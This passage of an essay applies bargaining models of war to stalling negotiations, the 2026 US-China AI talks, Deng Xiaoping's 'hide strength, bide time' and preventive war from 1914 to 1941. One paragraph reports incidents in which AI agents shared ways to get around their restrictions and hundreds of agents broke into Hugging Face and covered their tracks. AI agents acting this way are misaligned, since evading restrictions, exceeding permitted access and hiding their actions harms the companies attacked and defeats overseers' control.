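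If γ is 10 per cent and α is 45 per cent, the odds that A is rising double with each delay. If B puts the chance that A is rising at 10 per cent after the first delay, it will put it at 18 per cent after the second, then at 31, 47 and 64 per cent. Suppose B attacks once its estimate passes 60 per cent. A can then delay four times without being attacked, which gives it only about a 34 per cent chance of completing its rise in time. Stalling therefore suits a state that needs a few months much better than one that needs many years. B will also attack sooner if it expects a larger or faster shift.

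### Two negotiations with Japan

Japan faced a stalling opponent twice in twelve years and went to war only the first time. In August 1903 it opened talks with Russia over Manchuria and Korea. Russia had broken a promise to withdraw its troops from Manchuria and was still building railways there and bases in northern Korea. Russia took 52 days to send its first counter-proposal and about six weeks to send its second. The Russians said they were delayed because the emperor was on holiday, the empress was ill, and they had to consult the viceroy at Port Arthur, their base in Manchuria.

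The viceroy wanted to prolong the talks so that Russia could reinforce Manchuria, and in late December the emperor said that time was on Russia's side. By January 1904 Japan's leaders agreed that Russia was building up its forces while refusing to negotiate seriously over Manchuria, and in February they went to war. The statesman Itō Hirobumi expressed the fear of a bad peace that Fearon describes when he wrote that without a war Japan would eventually have to "kowtow to the Russian governor of one of her frontier provinces".

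The case fits the model less neatly in that Japan was suspicious long before it decided to fight. By September its foreign minister was complaining that the Russians seemed to want only delay. Some of the Russian excuses were also true, and a rising state can hide deliberate delay most easily when its bureaucracy really is slow. The emperor had given the viceroy part of the responsibility for the talks, and every reply had to pass through both Port Arthur and St Petersburg.

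In January 1915, Japan presented China with twenty-one demands that would have given Japan control over vital functions of the Chinese government. China was far weaker, but its leaders knew that the harshest demands, known as Group V, conflicted with the treaty rights of Western countries. They delayed a settlement so that they would have time to bring in Britain and the United States.

Foreign minister Lu Tseng-Tsiang pleaded poor health and a full schedule to persuade the Japanese to meet three times a week rather than daily. He had his staff serve tea and cigarettes with enough ceremony to take up about an hour of each three-hour meeting. When the Japanese pressed him for an answer, he said he had to consult the president. Meanwhile, Chinese diplomats leaked the demands. In early March, British politicians still saw little wrong with them, but by late April Britain had decided to support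 China. In early May, Britain and the United States asked Japan to drop Group V. Japan gave up its most objectionable demands.

Some Japanese officers wanted to use force when the talks dragged on. Dong argues that the government overruled them because it did not expect China to become stronger. Europe was at war, the first Western reactions had been mild, and China had agreed not to reveal the demands. In 1903, by contrast, Japan already expected Russia to grow stronger before the talks began, because of the railways and the troops.

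Japan would plausibly have fought in 1915 if it had understood what Lu was doing, but nobody can observe that, and Britain and America might have deterred it. Dong chose the two cases to illustrate the model and calls for a larger collection of cases to test it. The two cases do show that waiting can benefit states in very different ways. Russia needed to move an army across a continent in full view of its enemy, while China needed only to change the views of the British and American governments.

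### The American argument in 2026

In 2026 several Americans argued for holding out against China on AI, or for keeping talks narrow. They presented the United States as the state that would gain by waiting. On 14 May, during a summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that China was interested in discussing AI guardrails because the United States was ahead. He did not think there would be such discussions if China were leading, according to the Reuters report *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). In June he again said the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", as quoted in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026).

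President Trump drew a stronger conclusion in September, just after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

Bessent's remark is a good reason to keep a lead, but it is a reason to delay a deal only if the lead will grow. If the lead gives Washington leverage and stays the same size, Washington can use it as well this year as next. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, reported in January that experts put the lead at a few months and warned that it might not last.

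Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under President Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* before the Beijing summit. He put the American lead in AI at eight months and proposed widening it to 18 or 24 months by closing the loopholes in American export controls that let Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle advanced chips. He expected China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so he thought it depended heavily on American technology. In the meantime, he thought the two governments could discuss AI safety, but not the controls.

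McGuire opposes a broad deal now because he thinks China would either refuse it or break it. As long as Beijing thinks it can catch up, he argues, it will reject any real limit on its own development and use talks to seek access to technology. The United States sent technical experts to the only official talks on AI safety under Biden, in 2024, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The two countries agreed that year that humans would always decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but McGuire doubts that this is a model for agreements that would constrain China's AI. He also believes nobody could verify such an agreement today.

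McGuire expects the incentives to change if the American lead becomes much larger and keeps growing. Beijing would then see American AI as a threat to its security and would want limits on it, even modest ones. It would also be more likely to keep its word, because better American AI would help Washington detect and punish violations. McGuire rejects two alternatives as gambles: relaxing the controls and hoping for good faith, or leaving things as they are until an AI crisis frightens both sides into cooperating, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. He wants the United States to actively bring about its rise rather than simply wait for it.

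That policy lacks the concealment in Dong's model, because an American government that openly tightened export controls to widen the gap would leave Beijing in no doubt. The strategy would have to rely instead on the other condition that makes waiting worthwhile, a rival that sees the shift but will not fight over it. Even then, China would have options that B lacks. It could build more of its own chips, or use distillation, which means training its own models on the answers of American ones. McGuire himself describes a distillation campaign, and if it worked, the shift the United States was waiting for would not happen.

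### What waiting costs

The main objection is that waiting is risky even if China never attacks. While the two countries compete, either may build AI that it cannot control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told *Fortune* in September 2026 that the two countries should not take that risk in a race for dominance. He said an agreement need not be hard: "This is like a one-page document." *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), which reports his remarks, is much less optimistic about an agreement.

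A larger lead in AI does not protect the leading state from its own systems. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, points to two incidents that year that involved OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and no Chinese model or laboratory. In one, the agents posted about 18,000 messages on an abandoned German website, where they shared ways to get around their restrictions. In the other, nearly 700 agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and covered their tracks.

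An extension of Dong's example shows how much risk a rising state could accept. Suppose that delay brings a probability x of a disaster that leaves nothing to divide in the second stage, and that a prompt settlement would prevent it. If B waits, stalling is worth 0.06 + 0.8w(1 − x) to A, compared with 0.35 from settling. If A's rise would take w to 0.75, A does better by stalling as long as x is below about 52 per cent. If w would reach only 0.45, the limit is about 19 per cent, and at 0.40 it is 9 per cent. Even these limits are too high, because the calculation includes only the loss of the disputed prize, and an AI disaster could do a country far more harm than that.

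Defenders of waiting can reply that the comparison assumes a settlement would work. If McGuire is right that China would not keep an agreement made now, refusing one gives up very little safety. Narrow talks could still deal with dangers that both governments recognise, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. A bigger lead might also make development safer. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company Anthropic, argues that a close race would press companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. The company expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate, since it competes with the Chinese laboratories whose access to chips it wants to restrict.

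The reply is stronger against a broad treaty than against a limited deal on keeping AI under control. In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts for the September summit, and most contributors expected little from it. Kevin Allison thought the best possible result was a working group, a hotline or a framework for later talks, because the two governments mean different things by risk. But Emily Otto saw common ground in the control problem, since either country would be desperate to stop an AI that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction. If she is right, a limited agreement might hold without a larger American lead, and waiting for that lead would give up some safety.

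Extra time also helps only if the leader uses it for caution. A company or government that uses a 24-month lead to try to reach 36 months gains no safety from it. If the lead is still growing at 24 months, the argument for waiting applies just as it did at eight months, so a government that waits needs to decide in advance how large a lead would be enough for it to sign an agreement. Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acts soon, but warns that the opportunity may not last.

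## Deng Xiaoping's policy of hiding strength and biding time

China is the best-known example of a rising state that waited. Many people credit Deng Xiaoping, who led the country from the late 1970s, with advising his successors to *taoguang yanghui*, literally "hide brightness, nourish obscurity". From 2002 onwards, the Pentagon's reports on Chinese military power translated this as "hide our capabilities and bide our time". An essay on the Chinese news site Huanqiu objects that this translation suggests a country waiting for its chance to make a comeback.

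In English, "hiding strength and biding time" describes a state that waits because it expects to be stronger later, but the Chinese phrase can also mean just modesty. In *Diplomatic words of wisdom*, the former diplomat Yang (2011) traces the first half of the phrase to a prince of the fifth or sixth century who wrote about sages withdrawing from public life. Song dynasty writers used the second half to describe self-cultivation.

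### What Deng said and what others attributed to him

In June 1989 the Chinese army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square, and Western governments responded with sanctions. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe that year, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. China and the United States no longer had a common enemy, and Chinese leaders began to see the United States as their main threat.

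The phrase *taoguang yanghui* (hide strength and bide time) does not appear in the talk to which people usually trace the advice. Deng gave that talk to colleagues on 4 September 1989, and it was published in English as *With Stable Policies of Reform and Opening To the Outside World*. *中国外交における「韜光養晦」の再検討* (Yamazaki, 2018), a Japanese study of the phrase's history, finds that he told them to observe calmly, hold their ground, respond calmly and get on with their work. The only use of the phrase by Deng that Yamazaki could find in an official publication dates from April 1992. According to the summary in Lye's *China global governance*, Deng said then that if China kept a low profile and worked hard for some years, it would become a big political power and have more weight in the world.

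The longer "24-character" guideline is less securely traced to Deng. Under its six four-character phrases, China should observe calmly, secure its position, handle affairs coolly, hide its capabilities and bide its time (*taoguang yanghui*), keep a low profile and never claim leadership. A Hong Kong magazine attributed the guideline to Deng in November 1991. Later versions differ in length, wording and order. In 1994 the foreign minister, Qian Qichen, wrote a reference article on Deng's foreign policy that listed several of these maxims but left out *taoguang yanghui*. He included it in a speech in December 1995, and other officials soon began using it.

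Yamazaki argues that the foreign ministry promoted the phrase to restrain hardliners at home. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, the army and much of the public favoured a tougher line, while diplomats had to make concessions, for example to get China into the World Trade Organization. Citing Deng protected the diplomats from accusations of weakness. Yamazaki concedes that this evidence is circumstantial. An article from a party school in Wuhan had described the phrase as party guidance in May 1991, so the ministry probably popularised it rather than invented it. But if he is right about its purpose, patience was one side of a dispute within China, which the bargaining models leave out because they treat each state as a single decision-maker.

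### Leaving the islands to a wiser generation

In 1978, eleven years before his 1989 talk, Deng postponed a dispute with Japan on similar grounds. Japan controls a group of small islands in the East China Sea, the Senkakus, which China claims and calls the Diaoyu Islands. That April, while the two governments were working towards a peace treaty, many armed Chinese fishing boats gathered near the islands. Eldridge has studied the episode in detail.

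In October Deng went to Tokyo to complete the treaty. According to the Japanese minutes, in the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting between Prime Minister Fukuda and Vice Premier Deng* (1978), he raised the islands at the end of a long conversation, as though he had just remembered them. "Our generation may not have enough wisdom to resolve it," he said, but the next generation probably would. Fukuda thanked him for a frank exchange of views and went on to talk about the spirit of the treaty.

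Deng kept China's claim to the Senkaku, or Diaoyu, Islands while postponing the dispute with Japan over them. In 1979 China proposed that the two countries develop the resources around the islands together and set sovereignty aside. Deng later suggested the same approach to the Philippines for the Spratly, or Nansha, Islands in the South China Sea. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Set aside dispute and pursue joint development* lists four elements of this policy, the first of which is that the territory belongs to China. This arrangement is close to a renegotiated settlement, since the two sides share some benefits now and leave ownership open.

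By waiting, China gave up the use of the islands and left Japan in control of them for decades. China probably could not have got much more in 1978, and a lasting settlement on the terms then available would probably have confirmed Japan's ownership. Postponement kept China's claim alive and protected Japanese help with modernisation, which China needed more than the islands. Fukuda offered that help at the same meeting, except for the armed forces, and Deng replied that China would probably still be poor even after it had modernised and would go on needing it.

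Japan had little reason to force a settlement either, because it already held the islands. In 1903, by contrast, each month of delay let Russia strengthen its control of Manchuria. Deng also proposed the delay openly, whereas a rising state in Dong's model has to make its stalling look accidental.

The dispute resurfaced in February 1992, when China passed a law on its territorial sea that named the islands as Chinese, after its army and foreign ministry had argued over how to treat them. In September 2010 Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain after a collision near the islands, and Beijing reacted angrily. The following month Japan's foreign minister, Seiji Maehara, told parliament that Deng had made his proposal to shelve the dispute "one-sidedly" and that Japan had never agreed to it (The Japan Times, *'78 Senkaku accord unrecognized*, 2010). Japan's position was that no territorial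 dispute existed.

When the Japanese government bought the islands from their private owner in 2012, the quarrel over what the two countries had agreed in the past grew worse. A Chinese reply in China Daily (2012) accused Japan's foreign minister, Koichiro Gemba, of quoting only part of an earlier conversation about the islands. Nishikura (2017) recalls that people in Japan argued over which country had taken the dispute "off the shelf". The 1978 minutes show Deng proposing to set the dispute aside, but they contain no signed agreement. They also cannot settle China's claim that the two governments had already agreed to set it aside when they established relations in 1972. The informality of the postponement was therefore a disadvantage for China, because Japan could later deny that it had ever happened.

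By then China had far more means of pressure. It had used economic coercion against Japan and was refitting its first aircraft carrier, and in 2013 it declared an air defence zone over the East China Sea. Japan still controls the islands, as *The China-Japan Clash Over the Diaoyu/Senkaku Islands* (2025) notes. One reason may be that the islands are small, so the losses from a war would be large relative to their value. If China's losses equalled 1.2 times what the islands are worth to it, even certain victory would leave it worse off by 0.2 times their worth. China could not then credibly threaten to fight for the islands alone, however strong it became, though its growth would still help it apply pressure short of war.

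### The revisions under Hu and Xi

President Hu Jintao changed the guideline in July 2009, at a conference of China's ambassadors. Officials had already paired *taoguang yanghui* with a second phrase, *yousuo zuowei*, or "get something accomplished". Hu told the diplomats to "uphold" the first and "actively" pursue the second. Bonnie Glaser and Benjamin Dooley describe the change in the Jamestown Foundation's *China's 11th Ambassadorial Conference Signals Continuity and Change in Foreign Policy*. Their Chinese sources said that officials had argued fiercely over the wording and that Hu himself decided to add "actively".

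The published reports of the conference left out the whole formula. Chinese scholars told Glaser and Dooley that this was because foreigners read the phrase as evidence of a hidden plan to dominate, and because many Chinese thought it too passive for a country as strong as China had become. A government that is biding its time may therefore have to hide this from its own public, in addition to hiding its ambitions from its rivals.

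After Xi Jinping took over in 2012, officials adopted a new slogan, *fenfa youwei* ("striving for achievement"), which became prominent in 2013. In *China Must Not Overplay its Strategic Hand*, Yan Xuetong (2017), a prominent Chinese scholar of international relations, dates the change in Chinese diplomacy to 2012–2014. He had welcomed the change in an earlier article, finding that China's foreign relations had improved over the previous two years and that the new strategy served the country better than keeping a low profile (Yan 2014). Xi also went further than Hu in practice, building up and militarising reefs in the South China Sea.

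### A strategy tied to the balance of power, or a habit of modesty

*The long game* (Doshi, 2021) makes the strongest case that China was deliberately waiting, drawing on a large collection of party documents and leaders' speeches. As Mastro (2022) summarises Doshi's theory, a rising state chooses its strategy based on how far it trails the leading state and how threatened by that state it feels. After 1989 China was weak and felt threatened, so it quietly tried to blunt American power. It bought weapons that would make it harder for American forces to intervene near its coast, and joined regional organisations partly to stall American plans. After the 2008 financial crisis, its leaders thought the gap was closing and began to build their own influence more openly.

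Doshi's best evidence is what Chinese leaders told their own officials. His Brookings essay, *Hu's to blame for China's foreign assertiveness?*, reports that Deng, Jiang Zemin and Hu all tied China's low profile to the "international balance of power", which implied it would end when the balance changed. Hu revised the policy in a speech a year after the global financial crisis began. In the same speech, he called for a firmer line on territorial disputes and for roads, railways and energy links to bind China's neighbours to it. Doshi therefore thinks the shift began before Xi and would have continued under another leader.

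Yang rejects this reading. He says that Deng did not mean the low profile as a "provisional stand", and that it suits a country when things are going well as much as when they are going badly. Deng could be blunt even while China was weak. In October 1989 he told former US president Richard Nixon that the United States had been deeply involved in that year's unrest and that China was the victim, according to a translation published by the USC US-China Institute. But Yang's denial is weak evidence, because an official of a country that was biding its time would say the same.

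Yamazaki's better argument against a secret plan is that Chinese officials spread the phrase widely from 1996, which they would hardly have done if they had wanted to conceal a strategy. He adds that the phrase never appeared in the foreign ministry's annual reports or the documents of major party congresses, and concludes that it was never official policy. This weakens the idea of a single plan handed down from Deng, but it does less damage to Doshi's claim about leaders' thinking, because the speeches Doshi cites were addressed to officials.

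A third reading is that China kept quiet because trouble abroad would have disturbed its growth. Hu told the ambassadors in 2009 that diplomacy must "serve development". This reading is difficult to separate from waiting, because growth also makes a country stronger. The two differ mainly in what they predict once the country has grown. A government that was only protecting growth might stay quiet, while one that was waiting should start to ask for more.

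The record after 2008 only partly supports Doshi's argument. In 2006 Hu called the path to a world with several great powers "tortuous", and in 2009 he said the prospect of such a world had become clearer. But Glaser and Dooley report that the leadership turned down a larger foreign policy conference that year because it thought the world had not changed dramatically since 2006. They saw an adjustment rather than a major change.

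In *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, Johnston (2013) doubts that China's behaviour changed much in 2010. China had already fired missiles near Taiwan in 1995–96, and in 2001 it held the crew of an American surveillance plane for more than a week to extract an apology. Articles mentioning sovereignty in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, became more frequent in 2009 and 2010, but less so than after several earlier crises. Johnston's evidence predates most of Xi's actions, so it is stronger evidence against a sudden turn after the financial crisis than against a gradual one.

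Qin (2014), in *Continuity through Change*, makes a similar case for the early Xi years. He thinks Chinese leaders combine keeping a low profile with striving for achievement, and that many analysts inside and outside China, including Yan, wrongly treat the two as opposites. But he accepts that policy changed on matters China considers core national interests. Those are the matters on which a stronger state would raise its demands, according to a theory of postponed bargaining.

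### Why the United States did not act earlier

When the United States was far ahead of China, it could have tried to slow China's rise. Instead it traded with China on a scale that helped pay for the Chinese navy. It had clearly noticed what was happening, since the Pentagon quoted Deng's slogan to Congress year after year.

David Edelstein, a political scientist, explains such behaviour by how far ahead leaders look. He writes in The Page 99 Test (2017) that Britain in the 1920s had to choose between restraining Germany immediately and waiting. It was preoccupied with its economy and chose to wait. Germany also put off some of its demands, and the two countries cooperated more than one might expect. His book, *Over the horizon*, finds that leaders tend to put off dealing with distant threats, especially when they are unsure what a rising state will want, and prefer to benefit from cooperation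 in the meantime. In War on the Rocks, he applies this to China, writing that Washington was concentrating on more immediate threats while Beijing waited patiently.

The two-period model shows how much a patient state can gain from an impatient rival. In the earlier case, where A's chance of winning rose from 40 to 90 per cent, B attacked. Suppose now that B values the second period half as much as the first, while A still values them equally. War is then worth 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.8 to B. A can offer B 0.8 of the first prize, keep 0.2 and take the whole second prize. A ends with 1.2, compared with 0.7 from war. B's leaders accept because, when they sign, the deal is worth as much to them as war.

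On Edelstein's account, China needed an American government that cared more about the next few years than about the next thirty, and it did not need to deceive anyone about its growth. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because researchers can easily infer a short horizon from the same inaction that the horizon is meant to explain. American leaders may instead have looked far ahead and expected trade to make China friendlier. In either case, a rising state cannot count on the same tolerance once its rival begins to look further ahead.

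### How well the case fits the theory

China's experience shows that a rising state can put off disputes for decades without provoking a preventive war. It is weaker evidence that postponing settlements made China strong. In Dong's model, the rising state grows only if the talks continue. China's growth depended on trade, investment and calm, and it might have grown just as fast after giving up its claim to the disputed islands. By not settling, it kept the freedom to press that claim later.

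China did not wait on every issue. It fired missiles near Taiwan, for example. Nobody can observe how the United States would have treated China if it had been more assertive in the 1990s, or if it had settled its maritime disputes early.

Deng expected time to make the island dispute easier to settle. But Glaser and Dooley observed in 2009 that nationalism in China had grown along with the country's power, and that the public increasingly disapproved of restraint. Compromise had become more politically damaging for China's leaders at home, while Japan no longer accepted that there was anything to discuss.

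## The case that a declining power strikes first

Realists, who explain world politics by the competition for power among states with no authority above them, warn against counting on the tolerance the United States showed China. Some argue that a strong state with a rival catching up will want to fight while it can still win, and that this motive led to most of the largest wars. If they are right, a rising state that keeps postponing a settlement gives its rival time to decide on war.

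### Better now than later

Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, describes a motive for war that arises when leaders believe their state's military power is falling relative to a rising adversary's and fear the consequences. Levy's later essay, *Preventive War*, lists the consequences they fear as a weaker bargaining position, a rival that keeps asking for more, and perhaps a war on worse terms. The specific disputes between the two states matter less to these leaders than the shift in power.

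A preventive war differs from a preemptive attack. A government that preempts expects an attack very soon and wants the advantage of striking first, though it might prefer not to fight at all. Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in 1967 was preemptive, while its bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive. A government with a preventive motive wants a war soon, but it may still try to make its adversary start it. In 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann-Hollweg, insisted on letting Russia mobilise first because he was concerned about British opinion and believed the German Social Democrats would vote money only for a defensive war.

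Levy prefers to call prevention a motive for war rather than a type of war, because he knows of no war that this motive alone was enough to cause. Historians can then ask how much it contributed to a decision without having to prove that it was the only cause.

### When the motive is strong

Levy expects the motive to strike first to grow with the size of the shift, and to be stronger if leaders think the shift is permanent. In the mid-1930s the British government expected Germany's gains to be temporary, and Levy considers this a critical reason for appeasement. Speed also matters, because leaders who cannot tell how far a rival will rise judge partly by how fast it is rising, and a fast rise leaves them less time to rearm, find allies or come to terms.

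Leaders of a declining power also ask what the rival will do with its strength. When Czechoslovakia sold arms to Egypt in 1955, Israeli leaders already believed that a second war with Egypt was inevitable. They had failed to get arms from France or the United States, so they had no obvious alternative to striking first. Allies can provide an alternative, but Levy suspects that great powers are reluctant to rely on them for long, since alliances shift with domestic politics and personalities.

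The declining state's chance of winning now has a less simple effect. A low chance discourages preventive war, which is why weak states seldom start one. But Levy expects the motive to be weak too when the declining state is far ahead, because a small rival poses no immediate threat. In the two-period bargaining model, by contrast, a very strong state attacks when its rival's chance of winning rises only from 10 to 25 per cent. American inaction towards China in the 1990s fits Levy's expectation better than it fits the model.

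Some shifts in power are dangerous because a rival crosses a threshold, most importantly by acquiring nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed a Syrian facility in 2007 to prevent this, and American officials debated bombing North Korean nuclear sites in 1994. A government considering such a strike has to judge whether the rival will retaliate, whether the strike will destroy the capability, and how soon the rival could rebuild it. If the rival could rebuild within a few years, the gain may not justify the risk. A government considering a strike on a rival's AI data centres would face similar questions.

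Politicians bear the blame for a war they start, but they can leave the consequences of inaction to their successors. This should make elected leaders slow to fight preventive wars. But Levy cites psychological research showing that people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A leader who sees decline as a loss may therefore risk a war that they would reject if they weighed the dangers more calmly.

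### Copeland's theory of major war

In *The Origins of Major War*, Copeland (2000) turns the preventive motive into a general theory of wars that threaten the whole system of great powers. He assumes that states want security and can never be sure what others will want later. So the state most likely to start a major war is the one that has the strongest army but expects to lose its lead.

Copeland adds that leaders must see the decline as deep and inevitable. They judge this by economic and potential power as well as military power. Potential power means resources, such as population and raw materials, that a country could later turn into strength. A state that leads in all three can reverse a military decline by spending more on arms. A state that leads only in military power is in more danger, because its rival has a larger economy and more resources to draw on.

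Whether B does better by attacking depends on how likely A's rise is. In the example in which A's chance of winning rises from 40 to 90 per cent, war at once is worth 1.1 to B, and peace is worth at most 1.0 if the rise is certain. Suppose instead that the rise happens with probability s, and that A's chance otherwise stays at 40 per cent. B can then hope for 0.5 in the second period if the rise fails, so peace is worth up to 1 + 0.5(1 − s). This is less than 1.1 only if s is above 80 per cent, so a 20 per cent chance that A's growth will stall is enough to make a peaceful bargain possible.

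How strong a declining state must be before it starts a major war depends on the number of great powers. In a multipolar system, which has several, the others may join against an attacker, and a state that defeats one rival at great cost may fall victim to another. Copeland therefore expects major war only if the declining state is clearly superior in military power. In a bipolar system, which has two, the lesser states are too weak to exploit the great powers' exhaustion, so a declining state may attack when it is equal to its rival, or sometimes when it is weaker. Levy adds that bipolar systems may be more dangerous because a declining state has no other state of comparable size to turn to for help later. Other realists regard bipolar systems as safer, because two great powers watch each other's strength more closely and are less likely to be dragged into war by small allies.

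Copeland's evidence for the bipolar case includes Sparta and Athens, Rome and Carthage, and France and the Habsburgs. Each pair fought when the two were about equal. The Cold War fits this pattern less well. The United States could see the Soviet Union building a nuclear arsenal, and many American officers wanted to attack first. In a Gallup poll of July 1950, 14 per cent of Americans favoured declaring war on the Soviet Union at once. In 1954 President Eisenhower asked his National Security Council whether the country should get ready to fight, and said he meant the question seriously. But that autumn he approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war. Copeland finds that the state expecting to decline started each of the main crises of the early Cold War. This supports the weaker claim that decline made a leading state take risks short of starting a war.

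### Which side attacks

In power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958, the rising state attacks first, rather than the declining one. Organski pictured the world as a pyramid with one dominant state at the top. Peace is safest while that state is far ahead of any country that dislikes the existing order. War becomes likely when such a country has nearly caught up, and it attacks while still somewhat weaker.

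Copeland replies that a state has no reason to attack while it is still rising, because it can get what it wants more easily by waiting, even if it wants prestige rather than safety. This is another form of the case for waiting, and it holds only if the challenger expects to keep rising and expects its rival to leave it alone. Kim and Morrow object to the theory on different grounds. If everyone can see a shift coming, the dominant state should make concessions along the way, so grievances should not build up much. Nothing special should happen when the challenger catches up, either, because a rise to 70 per cent of the other state's strength should produce new demands just as a rise to 100 or 130 per cent does.

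Organski had expected war to come before the rising state overtook the dominant one, but he and Jacek Kugler found that Germany had overtaken Britain by 1913, before the First World War began. They rescued part of the theory by counting allies, because Germany's coalition had not yet overtaken Britain's. But Kugler and William Domke later estimated that Germany alone was almost as powerful in 1914 as Britain, Russia and France together. Copeland takes this as support for his view that a dominant military power started the war.

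The same war can appear to confirm both theories because Germany was rising relative to Britain but declining relative to Russia. Researchers must therefore show which comparison leaders had in mind. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino complain that power transition theorists have been surprisingly reluctant to do this. Xinru Ma and David Kang add that nearly all the cases in this literature are European and date from after the 1820s, so its lessons may not carry over to East Asia.

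Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) gives both sides a reason to fight. As a state grows, it can more easily change the rules and borders that the dominant state set, so it tries to. Defending them becomes more expensive for the dominant state, which can either raise more money or cut its costs. Gilpin calls preventive war the "first and most attractive" way to cut costs, since it removes the rival that caused them. Following Thucydides, he thinks Sparta fought Athens for this reason, and he believes most statesmen who had to choose between decline and war chose war. He also warns that statesmen soon lose control of the wars they start.

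### Germany in 1914

Germany before the First World War offers the most detailed evidence of leaders reasoning this way. Since the 1890s it had faced an alliance of France and Russia. Its general staff planned to defeat France first, leaving the eastern provinces almost undefended, and then turn on Russia. *Preventive War and the Crisis of July, 1914* (Moran 2002) explains that the plan could work only if Russia was slow to assemble its army. Russia was reforming that army and building railways, so the time Germany would have to beat France shrank each year.

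According to Levy, German generals were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but they feared that by 1917 they could no longer beat Russia and France together. In 1914 the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, estimated that Russia's railways would spoil the plan in "two or three years".

Moltke had reached his conclusion well before the final crisis. At a high-level meeting in December 1912 he said that "war is inevitable, and the sooner the better". Those present largely agreed but did little, because they thought the moment was wrong. The emperor wanted time to prepare public opinion. A few months later Moltke advised his Austrian counterpart not to provoke Serbia yet, since Germany would struggle to find "an effective slogan" for a major war.

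In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne. When the German ambassador in Vienna reported that he was advising the Austrians against hasty steps, the German emperor wrote "Now or never!" in the margin and called the advice stupid. Germany had restrained Austria in earlier Balkan crises, but this time it promised military support if Russia came to Serbia's aid.

Like Fearon, Moran concludes that Germany did not plan a world war. It wanted a local confrontation that would break the Franco-Russian alliance, and it accepted the risk of a continental war because its leaders thought one was coming anyway. Nobody was about to attack Germany, and Moran thinks this was obvious in Berlin. But its generals stood to lose the ability to take the offensive. This resembles the fear of a bad peace that Fearon describes, except that the generals seem to have worried less about future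 Russian demands than about their own freedom of action.

Historians disagree about how much weight this motive deserves:

- Fritz Fischer saw an unprovoked war of aggression. He was willing to call a war preventive only if the other side really meant to attack within a few years. Levy objects that the motive depends on what the attacker believed, not on what its target intended.
- Volker Berghahn thought that Germany's ruling elites feared disorder at home as much as defeat abroad, and saw an offensive war as a way out of both.
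- Vasquez, in *Was the First World War a Preventive War?* (2014), proposes a strict test. The preventive motive must be the primary cause, and any others must be absent or clearly less important. He treats Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia as the basis for another explanation.
- Williamson (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, describes how the view centred on Germany has lost ground. He begins with a Harvard historian who, two days before Germany invaded Belgium, named Austria's fear of a Serbian empire as the real cause.
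- Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany fought a preventive war but finds Russian and French leaders thinking along parallel lines, according to a review from H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists. If so, the motive does not show that Germany was mainly responsible.

If Vienna rather than Berlin caused the war, the motive would still be preventive, since Austria-Hungary feared decline as Serbia grew. But the decisive move would then have come from a weaker state backed by the strongest one, which fits Copeland's theory less well, although Austria could hardly have acted without Germany's promise of support.

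Russia's behaviour in 1914 is as puzzling as Germany's. If Russia was growing stronger relative to Germany, it should have kept the peace for three more years, even if that meant sacrificing Serbia's interests. Levy raises this question without settling it. The Russians may have misread the trend, looked at a different component of military power, or cared more about politics at home. A theory in which the rising state waits and the declining one attacks fits Germany's behaviour but not Russia's.

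### Japan in 1941

Japan attacked the United States in December 1941 even though Japan's economy was far smaller. Its forces were already at war in China, and an American embargo was cutting off the oil and other materials they needed. Japanese leaders thought a war was coming and expected their position to get worse every month. The attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor was meant to give them time to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies.

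In a commentary published alongside Levy's essay, Copeland traces Japan's decision to the trade barriers of the Depression, which led Japanese leaders to expect economic and military decline. He sees the decision as a desperate choice of the lesser evil. Levy considers the case an important exception to the rule that weak states do not start preventive wars, and a good example of leaders gambling to avoid a loss. Other scholars emphasize Japan's domestic politics and its leaders' psychology more than strategic fear.

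In the two-period model, no shift in power, however large, leads to war if the rising state already has at least an even chance of winning. The United States had a better than even chance against Japan, so in the model it could have offered Japan enough to prevent war, even if Japan was going to be helpless afterwards. The size of the shift therefore cannot explain why the two governments did not reach such a bargain.

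Washington may have had a preventive motive of its own. Levy suggests that Japan may have wanted to secure its regional superiority before the chance disappeared, while the United States applied pressure partly to stop Japanese expansion from eroding the American global position. Each side could then see itself as the declining power. The United States also caused much of Japan's decline through its embargo, which was meant to restrain Japan but also limited Japan's time to act.

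### How often declining states attack

Copeland reports that declining great powers brought on both world wars and the seven major wars he studied from before 1900. That does not show that decline usually leads to war. Suppose that declining states started all nine wars, but that great powers faced serious decline 60 times in the same period. Only 15 per cent of those declines would have ended in major war.

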